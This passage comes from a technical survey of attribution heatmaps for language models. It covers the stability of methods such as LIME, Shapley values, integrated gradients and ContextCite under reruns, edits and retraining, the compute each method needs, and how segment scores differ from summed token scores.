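Fewer measurements exist for generative models. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) describes a method that, like LIME, alters the prompt at random. The paper reports ten runs on the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", each with 64 altered copies. The standard deviation of the scores was only 0.0046 for GPT-3.5. Scores varied more for Claude 2.1 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and most for Llama. One prompt is weak evidence about these models in general, but the results show that the same sampling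 procedure can be much more stable on one model than on another. *More Than Words* (2021) proposes reporting such variation as the median Jaccard similarity over all pairs of reruns.

When a method has access only to generated text, the target score can be random. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that this can break some of the mathematical guarantees of Shapley values. For example, a token with no influence may get a nonzero score because the model's answers with and without it happened to be worded differently. The llmSHAP software can store and reuse the result for each subset of the input. This keeps an explanation consistent with itself, but the stored results still depend on the output sampled first for each subset.

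*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) analyses a case where one LLM call summarises a set of documents and another rates the summary. Both steps are random, and the variance of the rating is the sum of the variances from each. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of these ratings over many subsets of documents, so it contains noise from both steps.

### Editing the input without changing its meaning

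Research on this kind of instability began with tables and images, where a small change to the numbers leaves the input almost the same. Burger and colleagues report that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) and Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) found that such changes could produce noticeably different explanations. Text can't be changed as slightly, since even a synonym replaces one token with another. Researchers with access to the embeddings sometimes avoid this problem by changing those instead. Pramanik and colleagues add slight random noise to each token's embedding, recompute the scores several times and average their standard deviations. They report that, on the language model Phi-3 medium, HETA was more stable than the methods they compared it with.

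Editing a text can change its heatmap in two ways. The model may process the new wording differently, or the attribution method may react even though the model's behaviour has hardly changed. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the second effect in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*. They inserted the same adjective and noun into five similar restaurant-review templates and repeated this for 200 pairs of words. The classifier's output varied by an average of only 0.005 within each set of five, but LIME's score for the adjective varied by 0.109, about a quarter of its average of 0.441. Scores for the neutral nouns varied by 0.062, more than their average of 0.043. Some of this variation is probably sampling error, because LIME drew new samples for every sentence.

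XAIFooler, an algorithm by Burger and colleagues, replaces words with others of similar meaning and keeps the replacements that move LIME's ranking furthest from the original. The predicted class must stay the same, and the algorithm does not replace the top-ranked words. It can change up to 10% of the words, or three words in short texts. In one description of a skin rash and joint pain, it changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The predicted diagnosis was still peptic ulcers, but "joint" fell from third to eleventh place in LIME's ranking.

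The table shows the percentage of top words that stayed at the top, averaged over the three classifiers and calculated from Burger and colleagues' results.

| Dataset | Top words compared | Rerun without edits | Random replacements | XAIFooler |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDB | 5 | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| S2D | 3 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| GB | 2 | 90% | 75% | 73% |

On IMDB, XAIFooler displaced 27% of LIME's top five words, but rerunning LIME without any edit displaced 17%. Random replacements displaced only about two percentage points more than the rerun. Ordinary rewording of a long review therefore changed the explanation little beyond LIME's own sampling noise, and only a deliberate search changed it more. The attack looks stronger by other measures. For instance, XAIFooler changed the rank of the top words on IMDB about twice as much as a rerun did.

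The edits sometimes reduced the quality of the text. On IMDB, they raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, from about 34 to 66. On GB, three replacements can amount to a quarter of the text.

Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, asked how few word replacements an attack needs to lower the similarity of the explanations below a chosen threshold. They compared the original step-by-step search with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines a population of edited texts, on twenty texts from each of the two shorter datasets. In one S2D text, changing "really sick" to "truly sick" lowered the similarity to 49%.

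The success rate depended heavily on the similarity measure. On S2D, at a threshold of 50%, the genetic algorithm succeeded on half of the texts and the older search on 22% under a measure that gives most weight to the top ranks. The rates were 95% and 100% with Jaccard similarity, and 30% and 4% with a version of it that weights words by their scores. A success rate for such an attack therefore means little without the similarity measure and threshold used. The searches also made some edits that changed the facts, such as replacing "knees" with "hips" in a description of where a rash appeared.

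*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tests methods that trace unsafe behaviour in a chatbot conversation to particular turns and to shorter spans of text. The researchers paraphrased each user turn and scored the attributions against labels marking the true evidence. They used F1, which combines the share of marked units that are correct with the share of correct units that are marked. After paraphrasing, F1 fell from 61.9 to 46.9 for whole turns and from 91.4 to 88.0 for spans, though the drop for spans may be due to chance. These scores measure accuracy against the labels, so they do not directly show how much the paraphrases changed the attributions.

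### Retraining the model from another seed

Training usually starts from random weights, and different starting weights lead to different final weights. Because text is often redundant, two models trained this way can produce the same answer using different words in the context. If the context mentions twice that Ana lives in Lima, one model may rely on the first mention and another on the second. Both output "Lima", but their heatmaps would differ if they were faithful.

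Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) suggest in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* that redundancy may be one cause of the instability they measured. They trained pairs of classifiers for every combination of four pretrained models and four datasets. The two classifiers in a pair had the same data, training schedule and pretrained weights, but the new layers on top started from different random values. They compared heatmaps only for inputs on which both classifiers made the same prediction. As a check, they compared a trained classifier with a copy whose top layers they had reset to random values. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity of the top 25% of tokens.

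| Method | Two training seeds | Trained and reset classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input. With gradient norm, changing the seed altered the heatmap about as much as erasing what the top layers had learned. KernelSHAP distinguished the two cases much better. However, the reset classifier kept its pretrained weights below those layers, which may explain some of the overlap. KernelSHAP also uses random sampling, so some of its variation between seeds may come from rerunning the method.

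The attribution method and the model's training both affect this kind of stability. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) reports that its own method, ALTI, gave more similar heatmaps across ten BERT seeds than gradient-based methods did. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) changed the training instead, and the Jaccard similarity of attention-based heatmaps across four seeds rose from 0.33–0.44 to 0.41–0.56. Most of the evidence comes from small classifiers like these because retraining a large language model to compare heatmaps would be very expensive.

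Some of this instability is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) studies features that carry overlapping information, such as a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio. One model can rely more on income while an equally good model relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking must match the order in each model, a stable ranking must give the same order for both, and a complete ranking cannot contain ties. No ranking can meet all three requirements.

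Their theorem concerns the overall importance of features in a model, but the same reasoning applies to a single heatmap when two tokens are interchangeable. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores of $M$ separately trained models. The variance of the average falls in proportion to $1/M$, as it does with samples, and interchangeable features get equal scores. But the average is poorly suited to explaining why one particular model produced "Lima", because it also reflects models that weren't used to generate that answer.

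### Switching the attribution method

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared LIME, integrated gradients, three related methods and attention on two classifiers. They used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of tokens:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Excluding attention, the average τ between methods was 0.43 for an older recurrent network and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a transformer like today's language models. A τ of 0.11 means that two methods put about 55% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for random rankings. On IMDB, τ between LIME and integrated gradients was 0.65 for the recurrent network and 0.105 for DistilBERT.

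Sampling noise may explain part of LIME's low agreement, since Neely and colleagues used 1,000 samples and Burger and colleagues later found LIME unstable on IMDB below about 4,000. But it cannot explain all the disagreement, because the τ between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on the same DistilBERT reviews was only 0.14, and neither method draws such samples. (DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a baseline input.)

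Kendall's τ weights a swap between two unimportant tokens the same as a swap between two top-ranked ones. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) discusses this objection, but cites other work that also found widespread disagreement among top-ranked tokens. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna and colleagues, compared explanation methods on several kinds of data. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the methods agreed somewhat more on which features were in the top five than on their exact order. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation in that study was below 0.5.

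Similar disagreement appears when models write text. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) compared attribution methods for summaries of news articles. The rank correlation was 0.64 between attention and DeepLIFT, but only 0.1 between attention and LIME. Comparing scores for phrases or sentences would hide some differences in how the methods rank neighbouring tokens, but it would not make either heatmap more faithful.

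Two methods can also disagree, and both be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose the context mentions twice that Ana lives in Lima, and the log-probability of "Lima" is −0.2 with one or both mentions and −3.2 with neither. Leave-one-out measures how much the log-probability drops when one mention is removed, so each mention scores 0. Shapley values divide the total increase of 3.0 between the two mentions. Each gets 1.5, because a mention raises the log-probability by 3.0 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, and the Shapley value is the average over both orders.

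Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attributions to choices such as what it means for a feature to be absent or which altered inputs count as close to the original. For example, a method can fill the gap left by a removed word without regard to the remaining words, or only with words that fit them. The two options give the same Shapley values only when the features are independent, and words in a sentence rarely are.

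### From instability to unreliability

Researchers often treat instability as a reason to distrust heatmaps. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Two heatmaps of the same output differ substantially.
2. Nothing that influenced the output differs between the two cases.
3. For a given set of influences, only one heatmap is faithful.
4. At least one of the two heatmaps is therefore unfaithful.
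5. A reader who sees only one heatmap cannot tell whether it is the faithful one, and so should not rely on it.

The argument works best for reruns, where the model, input and question are all the same, so the second and third premises hold apart from tiny rounding effects. But the fifth step goes too far if it means discarding the whole heatmap. In Burger and colleagues' reruns, more than four-fifths of the top words reappeared, and a reader can see which words recur by repeating the explanation a few times.

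After an edit, the second premise is in doubt because the model's reasoning may have changed. XAIFooler keeps the predicted class the same, but the classifier can still reach it with a different probability or by relying on different words. Attacks such as TextFooler show this is a real possibility, since they flip a classifier's prediction with the same kind of replacement. A faithful heatmap should change when the model's reasoning does. The nearly constant output in Cai and colleagues' templates makes a change in reasoning less likely, but the same output can still come from different words. Deleting "joint" from both versions of the symptom description would be a more direct check. If the probability of the diagnosis fell equally in both, while LIME ranked the word third in one and eleventh in the other, the difference in rank would probably come from LIME and not the model.

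Retrained models usually don't compute the same function. Zafar and colleagues start from implementation invariance, the principle that two models computing the same function should get the same attributions. Their pairs of classifiers agreed on most test inputs, which is a weaker condition. Two models that agree on complete reviews may disagree on the texts with missing words that KernelSHAP feeds them. Differences between seeds are still a problem for anyone who uses a heatmap to learn about the task itself, such as which symptoms point to a disease, because a finding that disappears with a new seed reflects one trained model more than the disease.

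Different attribution methods can rank the same words differently. Neely and colleagues argue that several rankings may be equally faithful, so low agreement does not prove that most methods are wrong, and they recommend against using agreement to judge methods. Disagreement does undermine saying only that the model "relied on" a word, because whether that is true may depend on whether the method measured if the word was necessary for the output or how much credit it shared with other words.

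The argument does not work in reverse either, since a stable heatmap can be wrong. More samples reduce random error but leave a method's systematic error, or bias, untouched:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose broken sentences in the altered copies raise a word's LIME score 0.5 above its true influence, and $\sigma$ is 1. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 makes the score vary a tenth as much between runs, but the typical error only falls from 0.51 to 0.50.

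## How many model runs an explanation needs

Taking more samples makes an explanation more stable, but each sample requires at least one more model run. The table shows how many runs each method needs to score every token or every sentence in a 2,000-token prompt with 80 sentences of 25 tokens each.

| Method | 2,000 tokens | 80 sentences |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leave-one-out | 2,000 | 80 |
| Surrogate regression, ten samples per unit | 20,000 | 800 |
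| Shapley values, 100 random orders | 200,000 | 8,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^{2000}$ | $2^{80}$ |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward and backward | 50 forward and backward |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward and backward | 1 forward and backward |
| Attention weights | none extra | none extra |

Leave-one-out, regression and Shapley values all work by removing units, so they need more runs when there are more units. Each sentence has 25 tokens, so scoring sentences instead of tokens takes 1/25 as many runs for every method except exact Shapley values. Those are infeasible for both tokens and sentences, because even the 80 sentences have $2^{80}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$, subsets, which would take some 38 billion years at a million runs per second. If the text is divided into ten paragraphs, however, there are only 1,024 subsets, so computing exact Shapley values takes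 not many more runs than the regression over sentences and has no sampling error.

Gradient-based methods need the same number of model runs however many units they score. One backward pass gives the gradient for every token, and adding up the scores of a sentence's tokens afterwards takes almost no computation. Grouping tokens into sentences can still make removal competitive with gradients. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so integrated gradients with 50 steps take about as much as 150 forward passes. Leave-one-out over 80 sentences needs only 81 forward passes, including one for the full prompt.

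The figure of ten samples per unit is a rule of thumb. Sarpong and Commey list the compute LIME needs as its number of samples, which a user could fix at 500 for any text. But 500 samples can't determine 2,000 coefficients without an extra assumption, usually that most of them are zero. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influence through conversations with AI agents, relies on this assumption even at the sentence level. The median conversation in one of its datasets has 77 sentences, but the regression uses only 64 removals and returns a small set of nonzero scores.

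When few units matter, using sentences instead of tokens saves fewer model runs than the table suggests. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) draws on a theory of sparse signals in which the required number of samples grows with the number of important units, but only with the logarithm of the total number of units. That logarithm is 1.7 times as large for 2,000 tokens as for 80 sentences, so tokens would need only 1.7 times as many samples if the number of important units stayed the same. The true factor is probably larger, because an important sentence may contain several important tokens.

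### Longer contexts and longer outputs

A longer context raises the cost of leave-one-out twice over, because there are more units to remove and each run has more text to process. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, estimate the number of arithmetic operations as

$$2PTn(n-1)$$

where $P$ is the number of model parameters, $n$ the number of units and $T$ the number of tokens in each. Every run processes the $n-1$ remaining units, and each token takes about $2P$ operations. For a model with 8 billion parameters, scoring the 80 sentences takes about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations and scoring the 2,000 tokens about $6.4 \times 10^{16}$.

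If sentence length stays the same, a document ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much computation to explain. Integrated gradients would take only about ten times as much, since the number of passes stays at 50. Both estimates are slightly low for very long texts because they exclude the computation that attention layers use to compare each token with all earlier ones.

Models that reason in writing before they answer also add to the context. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) treats this reasoning as text that can influence the final answer and scores it along with the prompt. If a model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning after a 2,000-token prompt, there are three times as many tokens to score, and leave-one-out takes about nine times as much compute.

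Whether a longer output needs more model runs depends on the method. Suppose the answer has 300 tokens in 12 sentences, and someone wants a separate heatmap for each sentence. Each removal run gives the log-probability of every output token, so the same runs can be used for all 12 heatmaps. Integrated gradients needs 50 new passes for each sentence, or 600 in total. With this method, a separate heatmap for every output token would take 15,000 passes.

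Removal loses this advantage when an interface returns only text, because the model then has to generate a new answer after every removal. At 300 tokens per answer, leave-one-out generates 24,000 tokens for the 80 sentences and 600,000 for the 2,000 tokens. Because the number of runs alone does not show this difference, *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) reports forward passes, backward passes, generated tokens and elapsed time separately.

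### Cheaper leave-one-out

Leave-one-out repeats much of its computation. In a language model that reads from left to right, a token's key and value vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. When software removes sentence 60, it can reuse the stored vectors of the first 59 sentences and recompute only the last 20. Liu and colleagues calculate that this saves about half of the computation. Apart from rounding, the scores stay the same. Reusing vectors saves much less computation for regression, because a copy that drops half of the sentences at random usually differs from the original almost from the start.

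Using a smaller model saves more compute. Liu and colleagues take an answer written by a model with 70 billion parameters and measure how removing text units changes the answer's probability under a model from the same family with 8 billion parameters or fewer. With the 8-billion-parameter model, each run takes about a ninth of the compute. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, the small models' scores correlated strongly with the large model's. When a small model was used to discard half of the text units, the remaining half contained about 90% of those that most affected the large model.

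Liu and colleagues combine these techniques with a first pass over whole paragraphs and report speedups of more than 300 times. But a small model's scores show what that model relies on, which may differ from what the large model relies on. A user also needs a suitable small model, and the vendor of a closed model may not release one.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, go further and make the number of runs independent of the number of units. They give each token $i$ a weight $w_i$ that runs from 0, when the token is fully present, to 1, when it is removed. In between, the other tokens pay it less attention. The target score without token $i$ is then

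$$S(x_{-i}) = S(x) + \frac{\partial S}{\partial w_i} + \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial w_i^2} + \dots$$

with all derivatives taken at the full prompt. One backward pass gives the first derivative for every token. To estimate the higher terms, the method changes all the weights together in random directions, so each measurement carries information about every token. If the higher terms shrink fast enough, the number of measurements needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$. Halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many measurements, whether the prompt has 2,000 tokens or 200,000.

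Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method using the same kind of measurement can do substantially better. But each measurement takes more compute than an ordinary run, and the method needs access to the model's gradients. The experiment was small, with a single prompt of 12 short passages and a one-billion-parameter model. Liaw and colleagues acknowledge that removing the passages one by one might have been faster.

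### Learning the scores in advance

The method from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, called AT2, does its removals once, during training, and afterwards explains new answers from attention weights alone. A model has many attention heads, and some track the relevant text much better than others. AT2 learns one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$, and the score of unit $i$ is

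$$\phi_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that the head pays to the unit, averaged over the output tokens. To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and made 32 random removals in each. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how the removals changed the probability of the output.

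Training AT2 took about 64,000 forward passes, but each new explanation then took less than half the time of a single pass, even when the software had to recompute the attention weights. Regression needed at least 32 passes per explanation for similar quality. At that rate, AT2 makes up for its training passes after about 2,000 explanations. In the 2,000-token example, the same number of passes would produce only 32 leave-one-out explanations at the token level, but 800 at the sentence level.

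Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models and found that it performed about as well as regression with a substantial number of removals. On Phi-3.5-mini, averaging the attention of all heads worked poorly, but AT2 still did well. Coefficients learned from a general training set worked about as well as ones learned from the task itself. Coefficients learned on tokens also worked for sentences, so AT2 needs about the same amount of compute for both.

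AT2 requires access to the model's internals and must be trained separately for each model. Its scores can also be noisy, as they were in the needle-in-a-haystack test.

Other trained explainers use a separate neural network. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite Jethani and colleagues, who trained one to approximate Shapley values, and Covert and colleagues, who showed how to train on noisy attributions instead of computing accurate ones for every example. Sarpong and Commey describe a network by Dabkowski and Gal that predicts which parts of an input to mask. It gives nearly instant attributions, but someone has to check its accuracy too. An explainer that uses only the input may become outdated when a vendor updates the model behind an interface, since its attributions would still reflect the old one.

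### Choosing each removal from earlier results

Regression and sampled Shapley values use many runs on units that soon turn out not to matter. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this waste with a technique for choosing among options with uncertain rewards. The method tracks an estimate of each sentence's contribution and how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, it draws a random value for every sentence from the range that still seems plausible, runs the model on the sentences whose values are positive, and updates its estimates. Sentences that clearly help appear in most rounds, and uncertain ones appear often enough to be tested properly.

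Pan and colleagues report that their method needs up to 30% fewer runs for the same quality. They tested each method by deleting the sentence it ranked highest and measuring how similar the model's new answer was to the original, where lower similarity is better. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, their method reached a similarity of 0.525 with 20 runs, about the same as the 0.527 that SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, reached with 60. When they deleted the top three sentences, their method needed more runs, between 20 and 40, to match SHAP's result with 60.

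On news summaries, the two methods were nearly equal at 40 runs, and SHAP was slightly ahead at 60. The new method also beat ContextCite, a sentence-level regression, but that comparison is less controlled because ContextCite used a different target score.

The method assumes that the sentences' contributions add up, and Pan and colleagues warn that it can settle on a poor solution if it stops exploring too early. It also needs the output's log-probabilities, which some interfaces don't provide. It may take longer than the number of runs suggests, because each round depends on the last, while a regression can send all its altered copies to the model at once. Pan and colleagues chose sentences as units partly because tokens would greatly increase the number of possible subsets, so in practice their method's reduction in runs adds to the reduction from using larger units.

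### Searching for combinations

A single score per unit can hide how units work together. In "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" are each negative, but together they express praise. There are soon too many such combinations to measure them all. Eighty sentences form 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples, while 2,000 tokens form about 2 million pairs and 1.3 billion triples. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX* that earlier methods for measuring combinations could handle only about 20 units.

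SPEX can handle about 1,000, provided that only a few combinations matter. It chooses its removals with an error-correcting code, the kind of code that lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. Here the message is the list of units in an important combination, and the changes in the target score are the signal. With the settings that Kang and colleagues used, the number of runs is about

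$$3 \times 2^8 \times 5 \times \log_2 n = 3{,}840 \log_2 n$$

The formula gives about 24,000 runs for 80 sentences and 42,000 for 2,000 tokens, although the second number is outside the tested range. Using sentences instead of tokens therefore reduces the number of runs by a much smaller factor than it does with leave-one-out. But both estimates assume the same settings, and a text divided into tokens may have too many important combinations for the method to find with those settings.

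SPEX predicted the effect of random removals up to 20% better than methods that give each unit a single score. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when many combinations matter and may still need too many runs for many applications. For 80 sentences, it needs about 30 times as many runs as the regression in the table.

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for equally faithful explanations. It relies on a pattern Butler and colleagues found in language models, where an important combination of units usually contains smaller important ones. The method removes units at random, trains decision trees to predict the target score from which units are present, and then extracts the important combinations from the trees. Fitting the trees takes time, so the measured speedup was only about threefold for a small text classifier and fivefold for a model that matches images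 with captions.

Butler and colleagues used between two and eight times $n \log_2 n$ runs, which is about 1,000 to 4,000 for the 80 sentences and 44,000 to 175,000 for the 2,000 tokens. Larger units save more runs here than with SPEX because this formula assumes that the number of important combinations grows with the number of units. ProxySPEX did worse in simulations where important combinations did not contain smaller important ones. Its output is also harder to read than a heatmap because it includes combinations of words, which can't be shown by colouring each word.

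### When cost favours segments

The case for segments is strongest when a model is available only through an API. Integrated gradients, AT2 and the method of Liaw and colleagues can't be used then, because they need gradients or attention weights. At an assumed price of $2 per million input tokens, token-level leave-one-out on the example prompt processes about 4 million tokens and costs $8, while the sentence-level version costs about $0.32. A regression on copies of the prompt that each keep half of the text costs $40 with tokens and $1.60 with sentences. For 10,000 answers, the regression would cost $400,000 with tokens and $16,000 with sentences. Better sampling can reduce these costs, but the 30% reduction that Pan and colleagues report is much smaller than the 25-fold reduction from using sentences.

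Saving computation is a weak reason to score segments instead of tokens when someone has the model's weights and is willing to use gradients or attention. Those methods can score every token with the same amount of computation as every sentence, and AT2 does so in less time than a single forward pass. A user with the weights may still prefer removal because it directly measures how the output changes when text is missing. Larger units then reduce the number of runs, as they do for someone using the model through an interface, though stored vectors and small models also reduce the computation needed for token-level removal.

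## What a segment score is and why it is not just a sum of token scores

A segment score is one number for a run of tokens. One method scores the tokens separately and adds or averages the results. Another removes the whole segment and measures how far the target score falls. The two methods can give different numbers even when neither contains any error, because tokens may carry the same information or affect the target score only in combination.

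### Cutting text into segments

Segments are usually phrases, sentences, paragraphs or retrieved documents, which are texts that a search system has found and added to the prompt. Documents and paragraphs have visible boundaries. Splitting text into sentences requires a program that distinguishes the end of a sentence from the full stop in "Dr. Smith". Splitting it into phrases requires grammatical analysis, and there is often more than one reasonable way to do it. In "she moved to Lima", the segment could be "to Lima" or "moved to Lima".

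*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) mostly scores sentences, which it identifies with a standard sentence splitter. Its news articles averaged 32 sentences, and its Wikipedia articles, from the TyDi QA dataset, averaged 166, with a maximum of 872. HotpotQA prompts contain several short documents with titles. A title stayed in the prompt as long as any sentence of its document did, so titles never received their own scores.

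Units of at least one word avoid scoring fragments such as "pl" in "earplugs". But sentences depend on their neighbours. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the middle sentence is removed, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. The Ana context has the same weakness, since only its first sentence contains her name. Without "Ana was born in Oslo", "she" may no longer have a clear referent, and the probability of "Lima" may fall. The sentence would then get a positive score for supplying a name, but a reader of the heatmap might think Oslo had something to do with the answer.

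A citation points to text that supports a statement, while an attribution score is meant to show what caused the model to make that statement. If the model learned a fact in training, a sentence that states this fact may score close to zero. A sentence that contradicts the answer may also score high, if the model wrongly derived the answer from it.

### Length bias and dilution

Suppose a map gives every token a background score of $\varepsilon$, whether or not it matters, and the evidence in a segment adds a further amount $E$. For a segment of $n$ tokens,

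$$\text{sum} = E + n\varepsilon, \qquad \text{average} = \frac{E}{n} + \varepsilon$$

The term $n\varepsilon$ grows with length, so sums favour long segments. Suppose that in the sentence "In 2019 she moved to Lima", "Lima" scores 3.0, "moved" scores 1.0 and the other four words score 0.1 each. The sum is 4.4. An irrelevant sentence of 50 tokens that score 0.1 each sums to 5.0, so it ranks higher.

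Averaging the token scores corrects this mistake, since the two sentences average 0.73 and 0.10. But the term $E/n$ shrinks with length, so averaging dilutes the evidence in long segments. If "moved" and "Lima" appear in a sentence of 60 tokens, its average is 0.16, and a two-word heading whose words happen to score 0.2 each would rank above it. Taking the highest token score in each segment avoids dilution, but a long segment is more likely to contain a token with a large error.

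Length bias is worst for scores that cannot be negative, such as attention weights and gradient norms, because their errors never cancel. With signed scores, random errors partly cancel, but the typical error of a sum over $n$ tokens still grows with $\sqrt{n}$. If each token's error is about 0.1, the sum is typically off by 0.2 for 4 tokens and by 1.0 for 100. Long segments therefore tend to fill both the top and the bottom of the ranking. The typical error of an average falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is one reason to expect segment scores to be more stable than token scores.

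AT2, which learns a coefficient for each attention head, also uses sums. For each head, Cohen-Wang and colleagues add up the attention that all tokens in a segment receive. The coefficients are the same for long and short segments, so they cannot correct for length directly. However, the heads that contribute most to length bias are those that spread their attention evenly over the text, and training can give them low coefficients.

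A segment's score still depends on its length even when the whole segment is removed, because a long paragraph usually contains more information than a short one. The difference in their scores may reflect a real difference in influence. Dividing each score by the number of tokens measures influence per token instead of the paragraph's total influence on the output.

### Tokens that repeat or need each other

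Sums can also go wrong when every token score is correct. For two tokens $i$ and $j$, the effect of removing both is

$$S(x) - S(x_{-ij}) = \phi_i + \phi_j - I_{ij}$$

where $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ are their leave-one-out scores and

$$I_{ij} = S(x) - S(x_{-i}) - S(x_{-j}) + S(x_{-ij})$$

is their interaction. The sum equals the joint effect only if the interaction is zero.

In the earlier example of a repeated fact, leave-one-out gave each mention of Lima a score of 0, although removing both lowered the log-probability by 3.0. Their interaction is therefore −3.0. If both mentions are in one sentence, such as "In 2019 she moved to Lima, and Lima is still her home", scoring the sentence as a unit measures their joint effect, which the token scores leave out.

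If the two mentions are in separate sentences, however, removing either sentence alone still changes nothing, so both sentences score 0. Only a unit that contains both mentions, such as a paragraph, would score 3.0. Whether leave-one-out finds the evidence therefore depends on where the sentence boundaries fall.

The opposite case is a group of tokens that must all be present. Let the target score be $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$, where $x_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. Tokens 1 and 2 form one segment, and token 3 forms another. The regression in the table keeps each unit with probability one half and weights all copies equally.

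| Method | Tokens 1 and 2, scores added | Tokens 1 and 2, scored as a unit | Token 3, in the token map | Token 3, in the segment map |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Regression | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Adding leave-one-out scores gives the first segment 2, although the target score can only fall from 1 to 0. The Shapley values differ because all the credit goes to whichever unit arrives last and completes the product. The last of the three tokens belongs to the first segment two-thirds of the time, but when the units are the two segments, the first segment arrives last only half of the time. The regression gives the first segment 1/2 whether we add token scores or score the segments directly, but this is a coincidence, and the score of token 3 doubles even though its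 own grouping did not change.

Both 2/3 and 1/2 are valid scores. Summing token-level Shapley values gives a segment more credit if it contains more of the necessary tokens. If the output requires nine tokens from one sentence and one from another, the sums are 0.9 and 0.1, while scoring the sentences directly gives each 0.5. The equal scores are more useful to a reader who wants to know which sentences the output required.

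For Shapley values, summing the token scores and scoring the segment directly give different results only when an interaction crosses a segment boundary. If both mentions of Lima are in one sentence, each has a Shapley value of 1.5, and their sum of 3.0 equals the sentence's Shapley value. With leave-one-out, the results differ instead when interacting tokens are in the same segment.

Integrated gradients give a segment the same score whether one sums its token scores or treats the segment as a unit. The method moves all embeddings from the baseline to the real input together, so treating a sentence as a unit leaves the path unchanged. The sentence's score is the integral of the total slope over its tokens along that path, which equals the sum of their scores. In the product example, each token gets $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = 1/3$. A sentence-level map made with integrated gradients is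 therefore the token-level map at a lower resolution and adds no information about the model. The same holds for gradient times input.

### Removing sentences at random

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al.) is a surrogate regression with sentences as its units. It makes copies of the context, keeping each sentence in each copy with probability one half. For each copy, it computes the probability $p$ of the original response and converts it to log-odds, $g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. It then fits a linear model to the log-odds much as LIME does, but gives all copies equal weight. A LASSO penalty on the absolute size of the scores sets many of them to exactly zero.

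They chose log-odds because log-odds have no upper or lower limit, while a linear model of probabilities could predict values above 1. Scores based on log-odds are larger than the corresponding falls in log-probability. For example, if removing "In 2019 she moved to Lima" lowers the log-probability of the answer by 4.8, from −0.2 to −5.0, the log-odds fall by 6.5, from 1.5 to −5.0.

In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Just 32 removals were enough for ContextCite because two sentences were responsible for most of the response. The log-odds fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were present. Removing both had about the same effect as the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model fitted well.

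Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a sentence relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two. In both news summaries and question answering, often only a few sentences were relevant, even when the context was long.

ContextCite was tested on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One measure was the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. The other, the linear datamodeling score, tests every sentence's score. It uses new copies of the context with sentences removed at random, and is the rank correlation between the summed scores of the sentences left in each copy and the actual probability of the response. A value of 1 means that the sums rank the copies in the same order as the probabilities do.

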